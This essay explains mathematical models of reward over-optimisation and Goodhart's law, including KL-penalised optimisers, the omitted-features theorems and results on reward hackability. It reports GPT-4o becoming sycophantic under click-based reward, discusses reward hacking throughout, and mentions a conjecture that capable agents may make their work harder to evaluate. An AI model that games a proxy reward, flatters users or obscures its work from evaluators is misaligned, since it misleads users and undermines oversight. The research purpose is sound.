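# How far perfect-optimiser models describe reward over-optimisation

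## What does it mean to assume a perfect optimiser?

Reward over-optimisation is a failure of systems that learn or search by raising a score. The score is a measurable stand-in for what the system's builders want, and past some point it keeps rising while the outcome they want gets worse. Economists know this pattern as Goodhart's law, after a remark Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975. Most people quote a later wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

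Much of the mathematical work on reward over-optimisation in AI safety assumes a perfect optimiser, an idealised system that always finds the highest-scoring behaviour available, or studies the limit in which optimisation grows without bound. Real training runs stop far short of both, so it is not obvious that theorems about these ideal cases can be used to predict what a real system will do.

In late April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. The April update had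 added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

The *true reward* here is whatever OpenAI wanted from a response, which nobody can compute for millions of conversations. The *proxy reward* is the weighted mix of signals, including clicks, that training increased instead. A *policy* is a rule, usually probabilistic, that maps situations to actions. A chatbot is a policy because it gives every possible response to a prompt some probability. The *reference policy* is the one optimisation starts from, here the model before this round of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to weaken the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The clicks were often informative, but they sometimes favoured agreeable answers.

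### Disappointment and loss

A proxy can mislead people about the true reward without leading them to make worse choices. Suppose a score is the sum of the true reward and independent noise, each normally distributed with mean zero and variance one. Responses that score 4 then have an average true reward of 2, and responses that score 6 have an average of 3. Anyone who takes these scores at face value overestimates the true reward by a factor of two, and the error grows with the score, but picking the higher score is still the right choice. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. The team will disappoint a coach who expects height and ability to be as closely related among the chosen players as they are in general.

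Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, says over-optimisation has occurred between two successive points in a process if the proxy reward has risen and the true reward has fallen. A proxy can be wrong without causing this loss. In Wahi's example, the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is then wrong, but the responses are still ranked correctly, so no amount of selection on the score can do systematic harm.

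Writers on Goodhart's law make the same distinction in different terms. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak where further optimisation is useless for the true goal and strong where it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a benign version, in which the correlation between proxy and goal disappears among the top scorers while the goal still rises to its maximum. They call the law strong only where the goal falls to its lowest possible value in the limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang require only a negative correlation among the top scorers, so the two definitions of "strong" describe losses of very different size.

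The meaning of "reward hacking" also varies. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the term when optimisation shifts probability towards outputs that maximise the proxy and degrade the true objective. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses it only if the optimised policy ends up with less true reward than the policy it started from. In its example, a driving system that optimises average speed as a proxy for short commutes ends up serving commuters worse than typical human driving does.

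### Three models of an optimiser

The simplest model is an exact maximiser, written mathematically as arg max. It takes a function from actions to rewards and returns an action with the highest reward. The model leaves out where the optimiser starts, how it searches and how much effort it uses. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when several actions tie for the highest reward, exact maximisation doesn't determine which one is chosen.

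A richer model is a family of policies indexed by optimisation pressure. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines an optimiser as a rule that takes a starting distribution p, a proxy g and a power k, and returns a new distribution. At k = 0 it returns p unchanged. As k rises, the expected proxy reward never falls. As k goes to infinity, the probability concentrates on states whose proxy reward is arbitrarily close to the maximum, and the expected proxy reward approaches that maximum. (For bounded rewards these last two conditions are equivalent.) A *limit result* is a theorem about where the true reward goes as k goes to infinity. The definition allows an optimiser that shifts probability gradually as well as one that jumps to the state with the highest proxy reward as soon as k exceeds zero.

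The remaining option is to study a process that stops at some finite pressure. The analyst then has to define pressure as a number of samples, a distance from the reference policy, or a cut-off such as the top one per cent of options by score, which is how El-Mhamdi and Hoang measure it. Wahi cautions that the policy a given search method finds within a budget may not be the best-scoring policy within that budget, so even a finite analysis assumes a perfect optimiser if it assumes that the search always succeeds.

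### The Boltzmann optimiser

One family recurs so often in this literature that its details are worth having. The Boltzmann optimiser multiplies the starting probability of each state by an exponential in its proxy reward:

pₖ(x) = p(x) · exp(k·g(x)) / Zₖ

Here Zₖ is the sum of p(x)·exp(k·g(x)) over all states, which makes the probabilities add up to one. At k = 0, the distribution is the reference policy. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes the limit as k grows without bound as plain reward maximisation over whatever the reference policy could already produce. A state with a starting probability of zero stays at zero.

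The same formula comes out of the way developers commonly set up the training of language models. They maximise expected proxy reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and they measure the move by *KL divergence*. For a new policy q and a reference policy p,

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) · ln( q(x) / p(x) )

This is the average, over outputs drawn from q, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each output is under q than under the other policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits.

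Let β be the weight on the penalty, so that the objective is E_q[g] − β·KL(q‖p), where E_q means the average under q. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, shows that the solution needs no calculus. Set k = 1/β. Taking logarithms in the Boltzmann formula and rearranging gives

g(x) = β · [ ln( pₖ(x) / p(x) ) + ln Zₖ ]

Put this into the objective and the terms in ln p(x) cancel, which leaves

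E_q[g] − β·KL(q‖p) = β·ln Zₖ − β·KL(q‖pₖ)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on q. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when q equals pₖ. So the Boltzmann policy with k = 1/β is the unique optimum, and a weak penalty means high pressure. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives the same proof but writes the penalty as 1/β, so its β is the k used here.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, note that penalising KL and fixing a KL budget are two forms of the same problem, so sweeping k gives the maximum proxy reward that any method can get at each KL distance. In their experiments, common training algorithms stayed well below this maximum, including the reinforcement learning methods PPO and GRPO, and DPO, which trains directly on preference data. The Boltzmann policy at finite k, which perfectly optimises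 the penalised objective, is therefore also an idealisation.

### Four states at a railway junction

Cross and colleagues illustrate their theory with a junction where an AI system controls two switches as two trains approach. The true value is 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 if only the second turns, 0.4 if only the first turns, and 0 if both turn, because they crash. The proxy matches the true value in the first three states but gives the crash 1.0. The paper doesn't specify a starting distribution, so suppose that the reference policy chooses each harmless state with probability 0.33 and the crash with probability 0.01. Under that policy, the correlation between the proxy and the true value is 0.89, which most designers would consider good.

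Applying the Boltzmann formula gives these figures:

| Pressure k | Probability of crash | Expected proxy value | Expected true value | KL from start (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| 9 | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 1.19 |
| 25 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 1.44 |
| 50 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 3.49 |
| 100 | 0.999 | 1.00 | 0.001 | 4.59 |
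| limit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4.61 |

Up to about k = 9 there is only disappointment. By then the proxy has gained 0.21 and the true value 0.16, and an engineer who stopped there would call the training a success. Over-optimisation starts at that point, but the policy is still better than the one it came from until just before k = 25, when it starts to count as reward hacking by the threshold in *Correlated Proxies*.

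The true value rises and then falls because of the order in which probability moves. At low pressure, probability moves mostly from the 0.4 and 0.7 states, where most of it started, to the 0.9 state. The probability of a crash grows faster in proportion, but it starts at one in a hundred. Once the 0.4 and 0.7 states are nearly empty, almost all the remaining movement is from the 0.9 state to the crash. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove more generally that the gain in any reward under Boltzmann optimisation equals that reward's covariance with the exponential weights under the reference policy. For a small increase in k, the true value changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the proxy under the current policy. At the junction, that covariance starts at 0.04, reaches zero near k = 9 and is negative from then on. The proxy changes at a rate equal to its own variance, which cannot be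 negative, so the values in the proxy column never fall.

The last column shows that complete failure is surprisingly close to the starting policy, at ln(100), or about 4.6 nats. This is because moving all the probability onto a state that began at one in a hundred multiplies its probability by only a hundred. The distance also doesn't measure whether a move is good or bad. A policy that always sent both trains straight would be 1.1 nats from the start and earn 0.9, while the proxy-optimised policy, at 1.2 nats, earns 0.73. Wahi makes the same point more generally, giving a counterexample to the idea that the methods that move furthest are the most vulnerable.

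If the crash instead starts with a probability of one in a million, and the other three states share the rest equally, the expected true value at k = 50 is 0.90 rather than 0.16. The crash doesn't become the most likely outcome until k is about 127, compared with 35 before. The limit is still zero, because it depends only on which state has the highest proxy value. The results at finite k depend on the starting probabilities and the gaps between scores.

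### Where the errors come from

The junction has one kind of fault built into it, and there are others. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

- Regressional: selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the noise in it, as with the basketball players.
- Extremal: selection pushes into regions where the relationship between proxy and goal, sound in ordinary conditions, no longer holds.
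- Causal: someone intervenes on the proxy and the goal doesn't follow, because the correlation between them never ran through that intervention (Demski and Garrabrant's example is carrying an umbrella to make it rain).
- Adversarial: another agent with different goals exploits the proxy, like the people in colonial India who, as the story goes, bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

The crash state is an extremal fault because it is rare under the reference policy and wrongly scored. Demski and Garrabrant think, without proving it, that the four mechanisms tend to appear in a rough order as optimisation increases, with regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. If this holds, weak optimisation provides evidence mainly about the mildest fault. Similarly, an engineer who had the table's data only up to k = 5 would see both columns rising together and have little reason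 to expect that to change.

That is a fair argument for studying the limit. Demski and Garrabrant recommend asking what would happen if a system's objective were actually maximised, to check whether a design would stay safe as the system became more capable. This check works at the junction because it finds the crash at once, but assuming full maximisation gives a badly wrong forecast at k = 9 and a roughly right one at k = 50. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an undated encyclopaedia entry on AI alignment, argues that the trouble should grow with an AI's power because a wider search turns up more errors in the objective. The entry also acknowledges that nobody had yet convincingly written out the exact conditions for the curse, and it cites the normally distributed case, in which choosing the option with the highest proxy value remains the best strategy.

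A reassuring limit is no safer as a guide. Drawing on work by Khalaf and colleagues on selection among sampled responses, Wahi lists a curve in which true reward first falls and later recovers as one of the possible shapes. A proxy with that curve would pass a test at infinite pressure while doing harm at every pressure anyone could apply in practice. We therefore need to ask of each theorem when its limit is informative about the finite case, which means asking at what pressure true reward changes direction, what determines that point, and whether any real process reaches it.

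## What happens to the things a proxy leaves out?

At the railway junction, the highest-scoring state is a crash only because Cross and colleagues put the proxy's one error there. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a more general reason to expect bad outcomes in the states a proxy scores highest. People care about many things, most of which use up resources, and a proxy usually covers only some of what people care about. A system that maximises the proxy can score a little higher by taking resources from whatever the proxy leaves out.

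### The model

A state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each feature that people care about. A state s is feasible if each feature i is at or above its floor, bᵢ, and C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a cost function. The true reward U and the cost C are continuous and strictly increasing in every feature. The proxy reward V depends on only J of the features, where J is less than L, and is continuous and strictly increasing in those.

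In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the optimiser moves the world along a continuous path of feasible states, and the proxy reward approaches its highest feasible value as time goes to infinity. They assume nothing else about the path, so the optimiser is perfect in the limit but almost unconstrained before then. The model has no reference policy and no KL divergence, so the only measure of optimisation pressure is time, in arbitrary units.

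Their example is a content recommender with four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true reward is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy is the sum of only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. The recommender starts with high diversity and well-being, say 7 each, and 1 each of the other two, so its true reward is 16 and its proxy reward is 2. If the optimiser raises the two measured features equally and lowers the other two equally, the true reward climbs to 20, when all four features equal 5, and then falls to 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero. The proxy reward rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1, and over-optimisation starts when it reaches 10.

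### Why omitted features end at their floors

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the path converges to some state, every omitted feature is at its floor in that state. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the path converges to a state where an omitted feature k is above its floor. Lowering k slightly reduces the cost C without changing the proxy reward, which doesn't depend on k. Since C is continuous, there is now room to slightly raise a feature the proxy counts. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy reward, so the path can't have been converging to the maximum.

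This argument uses C and V but not U. Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that it therefore also covers a proxy and a true reward that depend on entirely different features, as when someone cares about x but maximises y because the two have been correlated. For the same reason, the theorem can't show that the final state is bad. If the omitted features matter little, it may be best to devote no resources to them.

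### The compactness theorem

To show that harm follows when omitted features fall to their floors, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need a condition on the true reward, which Neth calls Compactness. Ignoring the floors, the set of states that satisfy the cost limit and have a true reward of at least u must be closed and bounded for every u. Loosely, a large enough change to the world in any direction either breaks the cost limit or lowers the true reward below u.

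Neth gives a case where the Compactness condition fails. The constraint is x + y ≤ 5, the true reward is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Giving up a unit of x allows one more unit of y, which adds twice as much true reward, however large y already is. Maximising y alone therefore also maximises the true reward. Diminishing returns rule such cases out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that Compactness holds if the features contribute separately to the reward and the constraint, each unit of any feature uses at least some fixed amount of the limit, and the reward per unit of the limit used shrinks towards zero as a feature grows.

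They call optimisation *u-costly* if driving the proxy reward to its highest feasible value guarantees that the true reward ends up no higher than u. Their second theorem is then:

Compactness holds if and only if, for every level u, every permitted proxy and every feature k that the proxy omits, optimisation is u-costly whenever bₖ is low enough.

The proof of the "only if" half uses the same swap as the first. The states within the resource limit that have a true reward of at least u form a closed and bounded set, so the proxy reward, being continuous, has a maximum on that set. If k's floor is low enough, the optimiser can improve on the state with that maximum by giving up a little k for a little of something the proxy counts. The highest feasible proxy reward is therefore greater than that of any state in the set, so as an optimiser approaches it, the true reward must eventually fall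 below u and stay there.

The order of the quantifiers matters because B comes last, so it can depend on u, the proxy and k. In any one world, the true reward can't fall below its value with every feature at its floor. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's claim that the optimiser's states "will be unboundedly undesirable in the limit" therefore holds only across a series of worlds with lower and lower floors. Neth's restatement requires a suitable B for *some* omitted feature, whereas the original has one for *every* omitted feature. The original is more alarming, since a low enough floor under any single omitted feature is enough for the result to hold.

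### A worked example

Neth's main example has two features, say happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can go below zero. A state is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The true reward is x + y and the proxy is x. Among feasible states, the true reward is highest at about (3.32, 3.32), where it is 6.64. The proxy is highest at about (4.25, 0), where the true reward is 4.25.

Neth does not specify the route. For example, the optimiser could begin at (3, 3), which uses 16 of the 20 available units, and put the remaining four into x before taking anything from y.

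| Stage | x (proxy reward) | y | x + y (true reward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| y down to 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| y down to 1 | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| y at its floor | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Gaining the last quarter of a unit of x requires giving up two whole units of y. An optimiser that begins at (2, 2) can go straight to (4, 2), which raises the true reward from 4 to 6. It then follows the same rows until the true reward falls to 4.25. Both runs contain over-optimisation, but the second ends with a slightly higher true reward than it began with, so only the first is reward hacking by the threshold in *Correlated Proxies*.

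The second run avoids a loss because y cannot fall below zero. If y could fall to −0.27, that run would end in a loss too. For the true reward to end below 0, the floor must be lower than about −4.32, and for it to end below −100, lower than about −104.32. These three floors are the values of B for three different choices of u. However low the floor is, x never rises above 4.32, so nearly all of the additional harm adds nothing even to the proxy.

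### From Compactness to balance

Neth has two objections to Compactness as an account of when proxies fail. One is that Compactness doesn't guarantee that optimisation will leave people worse off. The example satisfies Compactness, yet the run from (2, 2) leaves people better off. The theorem shows that optimisation is harmful if the floors are low, but they may not be.

The other objection is that Compactness excludes every true reward with a lower limit. If U can never go below some number m, then the set of feasible states with a reward of at least m includes every feasible state, and that set has no lower bound. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which ranks all states in the same order but stays between 0 and 1. The optimiser ends at the same corner and people regret it just as much, but Compactness fails. The theorem is still correct, because a reward with a lower limit can't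 become arbitrarily bad. But it covers only unlimited disaster, and most of the proxies people worry about, such as test scores or citation counts, threaten more ordinary harm.

Neth proposes two conditions in its place. *Minimal Balance* holds if every feasible state with the highest true reward has at least one omitted feature above its floor. The optimiser drives all the omitted features to their floors, so under Minimal Balance it misses the best state. *Actual Balance*, which is stronger, holds if some omitted feature is above its floor at the start and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the start. The optimiser then ends up with less true reward than it started with. In the worked example, Minimal Balance holds throughout. Actual Balance holds when the start is (3, 3), because no state with y = 0 is worth more than 4.25, but fails when the start is (2,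 2).

Neth also measures the two kinds of loss. *Ideal proxy loss*, the regret of the proxy optimum, is 2.40 here. It is also the most anyone should give up to learn the true reward and maximise that instead. *Actual proxy loss*, measured from the starting state, is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2).

These conditions are easier to apply than Compactness. For example, a university department might maximise its number of publications. Nobody can say whether research quality can fall without limit, but the department's members can probably agree that they would be worse off than today if none of their papers had any significance, however many they published. That judgement is Actual Balance, the main assumption in the argument. Once people accept it, the conclusion follows in one step from the first theorem.

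Actual Balance is also stricter than it needs to be when a proxy omits several features. The recommender fails the condition because setting only diversity to zero and the other three features to 5.77 would give a true reward of 17.3, above the starting 16. Setting only well-being to zero would give the same result. But the optimiser drives both omitted features to zero and ends with a true reward of 14.1, below the starting value. The condition would only need to require that the starting state have a higher true reward than every feasible state in which *all* the omitted features are at their floors.

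Neither condition implies anything about speed. Neth acknowledges that working out when the decline begins requires further assumptions about the path, and adds only that it would be foolish to hope we are all dead by then. A proxy may also include every feature but weight them wrongly, which is a separate problem with its own theorems.

### What the model allows over short distances

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove some encouraging results about limited optimisation. They define a feature's *sensitivity* as the true reward gained per unit of resources spent on it. They show that in some region around the starting state, every rise in the proxy reward is also a rise in the true reward if two conditions hold. First, the proxy covers the J most sensitive features and values them as the true reward does when everything else is held at its starting level. Second, the optimiser is efficient,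 meaning that it never destroys resources and takes from omitted features only what it can use.

Outside that region, the designer has to change the proxy. At (4, 2) in Neth's example, a unit of resources produces four times as much y as x, so the designer should switch from x to y. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if designers change the proxy often enough, the true reward keeps improving until the J + 1 most sensitive features are equally sensitive. If the optimiser can also hold every omitted feature constant, and each new proxy covers the most and the least sensitive features, the process converges to the true optimum (given some further smoothness and convexity conditions).

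One of the paper's four reviewers for NeurIPS 2020, a machine-learning conference, doubted both remedies. The reviewer argued that holding omitted features constant can be harmful when the world changes by itself. If nobody mentions a tree's height, for example, the system has to keep cutting the tree to hold it at that height. The reviewer also objected that designers need the true reward to compute sensitivities, and if they had it, they could simply have the system maximise it. Neth agrees and suggests a weaker rule of stopping when things start getting worse. This requires knowing only whether the true reward is rising or falling, though even that can be hard to judge when effects arrive late.

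### How far the objections reach

Another NeurIPS reviewer accepted the proofs but thought the results relied heavily on the assumptions about strict increase. The reviewer restated each theorem in plain prose, which made the compactness theorem look close to a tautology: moving arbitrarily far must do arbitrary harm unless there is a way to move arbitrarily far without it. That criticism is fair for the compactness theorem, which mostly restates its own condition, but it applies less to the first theorem, whose conclusion about omitted features follows from a substantive claim about costs. The reviewer raised the score to 7 after Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offered to simplify the model.

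A third reviewer complained that the model had no clear link to reinforcement learning and that nothing justified assuming the true reward increases in every feature. The complaint about the true reward doesn't affect the first theorem, whose proof doesn't use it. The missing link to reinforcement learning is more serious for anyone who wants to predict the outcome of a training run, because the model has no learning algorithm. The fourth reviewer rejected the set-up, arguing that engineers build AI systems for specific tasks and test them, and that no fixed formula captures human preferences. The point about specific tasks is weaker now that companies sell general-purpose agents. The point about preferences still applies, although less strongly under Neth's conditions, because Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states and Minimal Balance requires only that some states are best.

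The NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) recorded the worries about applicability and philosophy but judged that the value of formalising "accepted lore" outweighed them. Rohin Shah, who edits the Alignment Newsletter, also welcomed the formalisation. But he has doubts about the wider picture and doesn't think an expected utility maximiser is a good model of what AI systems will be like by default.

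The objection that the model rules out efficiency gains is only partly right. Increasing any feature uses resources, but the state (2, 2) wastes some, so moving from there to (4, 2) improves one feature without reducing the other. People make similar gains when they fix wasteful habits or make deals that suit both sides. The model does exclude inventions that make more states feasible, because C is fixed.

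It also excludes omitted features that help to produce a measured one, which matters more for the first theorem. Suppose that x is a firm's output, y is the health of its staff, and the cost limit is x² + (y − 1)² ≤ 9, with neither feature below zero. Up to y = 1, healthier staff allow more output, so a system that maximises x alone will stop at x = 3 and y = 1. The best state for x + y is about (2.12, 3.12), so health ends up much lower than it should be, but the system does not push it to zero because that would reduce output.

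### Minimised or only under-supplied?

Economists had been studying the same question for decades. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a worker with several tasks, some of which the employer can't measure. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) places Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model in this tradition and explains the key distinction. Two tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes further effort on the other harder, and complements if it makes it easier. Holmstrom and Milgrom's example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. If teaching basic skills and higher-order thinking are substitutes, the bonus draws effort away from teaching higher-order thinking, and the school should reduce it. If they are complements, the case for the bonus gets stronger.

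Holmstrom and Milgrom also have a result as stark as the first theorem. The owner of a house being remodelled can measure whether the contractor finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. The contractor finds an hour equally tiring whichever task it goes to, and is happy to work a certain number of hours without a bonus. Under a fixed wage, the contractor will divide those hours however the owner wishes. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, makes an hour spent on finishing on time worth more to the contractor than an hour spent on courtesy or detail, so the contractor spends no time on the latter. Since Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the job is worthless without some unmeasured care, the best contract has no bonus at all. The omitted feature falls to its minimum without optimisation pressure having to go to infinity, because the contractor maximises exactly, the tasks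 are perfect substitutes, and the contractor has no preference between them.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to AI and drop the last of those assumptions. Their agent divides a limited budget of effort among N qualities, of which the evaluation covers K. Each quality has diminishing returns to effort. The agent maximises a weighted sum of the qualities exactly, with these weights:

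- for a measured quality, λ·rᵢ + (1 − λ)·wᵢ
- for an unmeasured quality, (1 − λ)·wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the quality's weight in the true reward, rᵢ is its weight in the evaluation, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. So the true reward, including the parts nobody measures, also partly drives that behaviour. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing how a system behaves with and without evaluation.

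The first proposition is that no unmeasured quality gets more effort than it would in the best possible allocation, and that the true reward is lower than it could be. If the first small amount of effort on a neglected quality is extremely productive (economists call this the Inada condition), every quality gets some effort, but the unmeasured ones get too little. Without that condition, some unmeasured qualities may get none.

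Suppose there is one measured and one unmeasured quality, each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it, and all the weights are 1. The true reward is highest when effort is split equally. At λ = 0.5, the unmeasured quality gets 20% of the effort and the true reward is 5% below its maximum. At λ = 0.9, it gets 1% and the shortfall is 23%. The unmeasured quality goes to zero only as λ approaches 1, when the agent optimises only for the evaluation, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

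Wang and Huang describe reward hacking as a "structural equilibrium", but their proposition compares the agent with an ideal allocation, not with a starting point. It therefore establishes only regret, a weaker result than over-optimisation. In the small case, an agent with a larger effort budget produces more of both qualities, so the true reward rises with capability.

Some of their further results don't hold as stated. They define a quality's distortion index as the agent's weight on it divided by its true weight, and claim that a measured quality with an index below 1 gets too little effort. In the small case with λ = 0.5, cutting the measured quality's evaluation weight to 0.9 gives it an index of 0.95, yet it gets 78% of the effort when it should get half. Effort depends on how a quality's index compares with the others, so 1 is the wrong threshold.

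Their second proposition concerns agents that use tools. They assume that the number of qualities grows with the number of pairs of tools, and that spending on evaluation grows more slowly. It follows that the share of qualities that evaluation covers falls to zero. They also conclude that distortion gets worse, but this doesn't follow. If the small case has 99 unmeasured qualities instead of one, and the other settings stay the same (including λ = 0.5), the shortfall drops from 5% to 0.5%, because the single measured quality now attracts only a small part of the effort. Falling coverage does serious damage only if the evaluation weights on the remaining measured qualities also grow.

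Wang and Huang conjecture that agents above some capability threshold will find it worthwhile to spend effort making their work harder to evaluate, and that the true reward may fall for a while as a result. They have only a partial argument for this.

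## How accurate must a proxy be before it is safe to maximise?

If a proxy omits something people care about, the designer can add the missing feature. But a proxy that covers everything can still contain errors, and no designer can remove them all. How much error is tolerable depends on how the designer measures it. It is almost impossible for a proxy to rank every pair of policies correctly, while a low average error on sampled outputs guarantees very little if the proxy is then maximised exactly.

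### Agreement on every comparison

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, and raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. Ties don't count as disagreement, so a *trivial* reward, which gives every policy the same value, is unhackable with any other reward. Two *equivalent* rewards, which rank all policies identically, are also unhackable. The remaining question is whether two rewards can be unhackable when neither is trivial and they are not equivalent.

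Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms. The true reward is 1 for each clean room, and the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot can only choose whether or not to clean each room, it has eight possible policies, and the two rewards are unhackable. If the proxy counts only the attic, the rewards are hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but lower on the true reward.

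If the robot can also act at random, the true reward and the proxy that counts two rooms become a hackable pair, although neither reward function has changed. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic half the time, earns a true reward of 1.5 and a proxy reward of 0.5. A robot that cleans only the attic earns 1 on both, so it has a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, in every environment with finitely many states and actions, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable over the set of all *stationary* policies only if they are equivalent. A stationary policy chooses actions with probabilities that depend only on the current state.

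The proof uses *visit counts*, the expected number of times that a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's expected reward is the sum of its visit counts multiplied by the corresponding rewards. This sum is linear in the visit counts, so policies that earn the same reward lie on a flat surface. Each of the two rewards has one such surface passing through a policy whose visit counts can vary a little in every direction. If the two surfaces cross, some achievable policy between them earns more of one reward and less of the other than the original policy does. The rewards can therefore be unhackable only if the surfaces coincide, and by linearity they then coincide everywhere.

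Excluding bad policies doesn't help, because the theorem holds for any set of policies that contains a small region with some volume. It still applies to the set of policies whose reward is within any positive margin of the highest, and to the set of nearly deterministic policies.

Finite sets of policies have no volume, and for them Skalse and colleagues find that unhackable pairs of non-trivial, non-equivalent rewards do exist. Their proof gradually changes one reward function into its negative, avoiding trivial rewards along the way. Before the ranking of any two policies reverses, the two must tie. At the first such tie, the altered reward no longer ranks the policies identically to the original, but it hasn't reversed any of the original's rankings. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in this theorem, which also requires that the policies' visit counts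 don't all lie on one line. Two policies are therefore never enough, since two non-trivial rewards must rank them either the same way, which makes the rewards equivalent, or in opposite ways, which makes them hackable.

Unhackability can be useful even over a small set of policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired proxy is unhackable over a set containing only the reference policy and the policy that is optimal for the proxy. This guarantees only that optimising the proxy doesn't leave the true reward lower than it was under the reference policy. That is far weaker than unhackability over all policies, but closer to what a developer needs to know.

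The theorem about stationary policies allows the optimiser to move between any two policies as long as the proxy reward rises, so it doesn't assume a perfect optimiser. It also doesn't measure how much true reward such a move could lose. Suppose the cleaning robot's proxy values the kitchen at 0.999 instead of 1. The proxy and the true reward are then a hackable pair, but no move that raises the proxy can lower the true reward by more than 0.001, and a robot that maximises the proxy exactly cleans all three rooms.

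Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They suggest ignoring small disagreements, or weighting disagreements by how likely training is to encounter them. But they also conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". This conclusion goes beyond their theorem, because the proxy with the 0.999 kitchen is hackable but still safe to maximise.

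### Low error on sampled outputs

Developers usually check a proxy by comparing it with human judgements on a sample of outputs. *How to post-train on a surrogate* gives a simple model in which this check fails. A good output has a true reward of 0 and bad outputs have a true reward of −1. The proxy scores the good output correctly but gives the bad ones a positive score, such as 1. If the reference policy produces a bad output one time in a thousand, the proxy's mean squared error on that policy's samples is only 0.004, even though the highest-scoring outputs are all bad.

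The paper also proves a bound that shows when low error is enough. It applies to the Boltzmann policy at pressure k and counts the KL penalty as part of the regret:

regret ≤ (k/2) × coverage factor × variance of the proxy's error

The variance is the one found in the labelled sample. The coverage factor is the largest ratio between an output's probability after optimisation and its probability in the distribution that supplied the labels. (It is the largest such ratio for any reward on the straight line between the proxy and the true reward.) In the simple model, with labels from the reference policy, the figures are:

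| Pressure k | Probability of a bad output | Regret | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 7.3 |
| 14 | 0.999 | 1.49 | 28 |

The bound is useful only when the optimisation pressure, k, is low. If the labels come from the reference policy and both rewards stay within a range of width w, the coverage factor can't exceed e^(kw). A small enough error therefore guarantees low regret for any fixed k, but the error must shrink exponentially as k grows for the bound to guarantee this.

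An exact maximiser's regret is at most twice the proxy's largest error on any output, because the proxy can undervalue the best output and overvalue the chosen one. However, a sample limits the error on rare outputs only weakly. An output with probability p and error e adds p·e² to the mean squared error, so a mean squared error of m allows an error of up to √(m/p) on that output. Low regret is therefore guaranteed only if m is much smaller than the probability of the rarest output the maximiser could choose. A response of 100 tokens (the word fragments that language models produce), each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about one in 10³⁰, so no sample of ordinary size can usefully limit the proxy's error on it.

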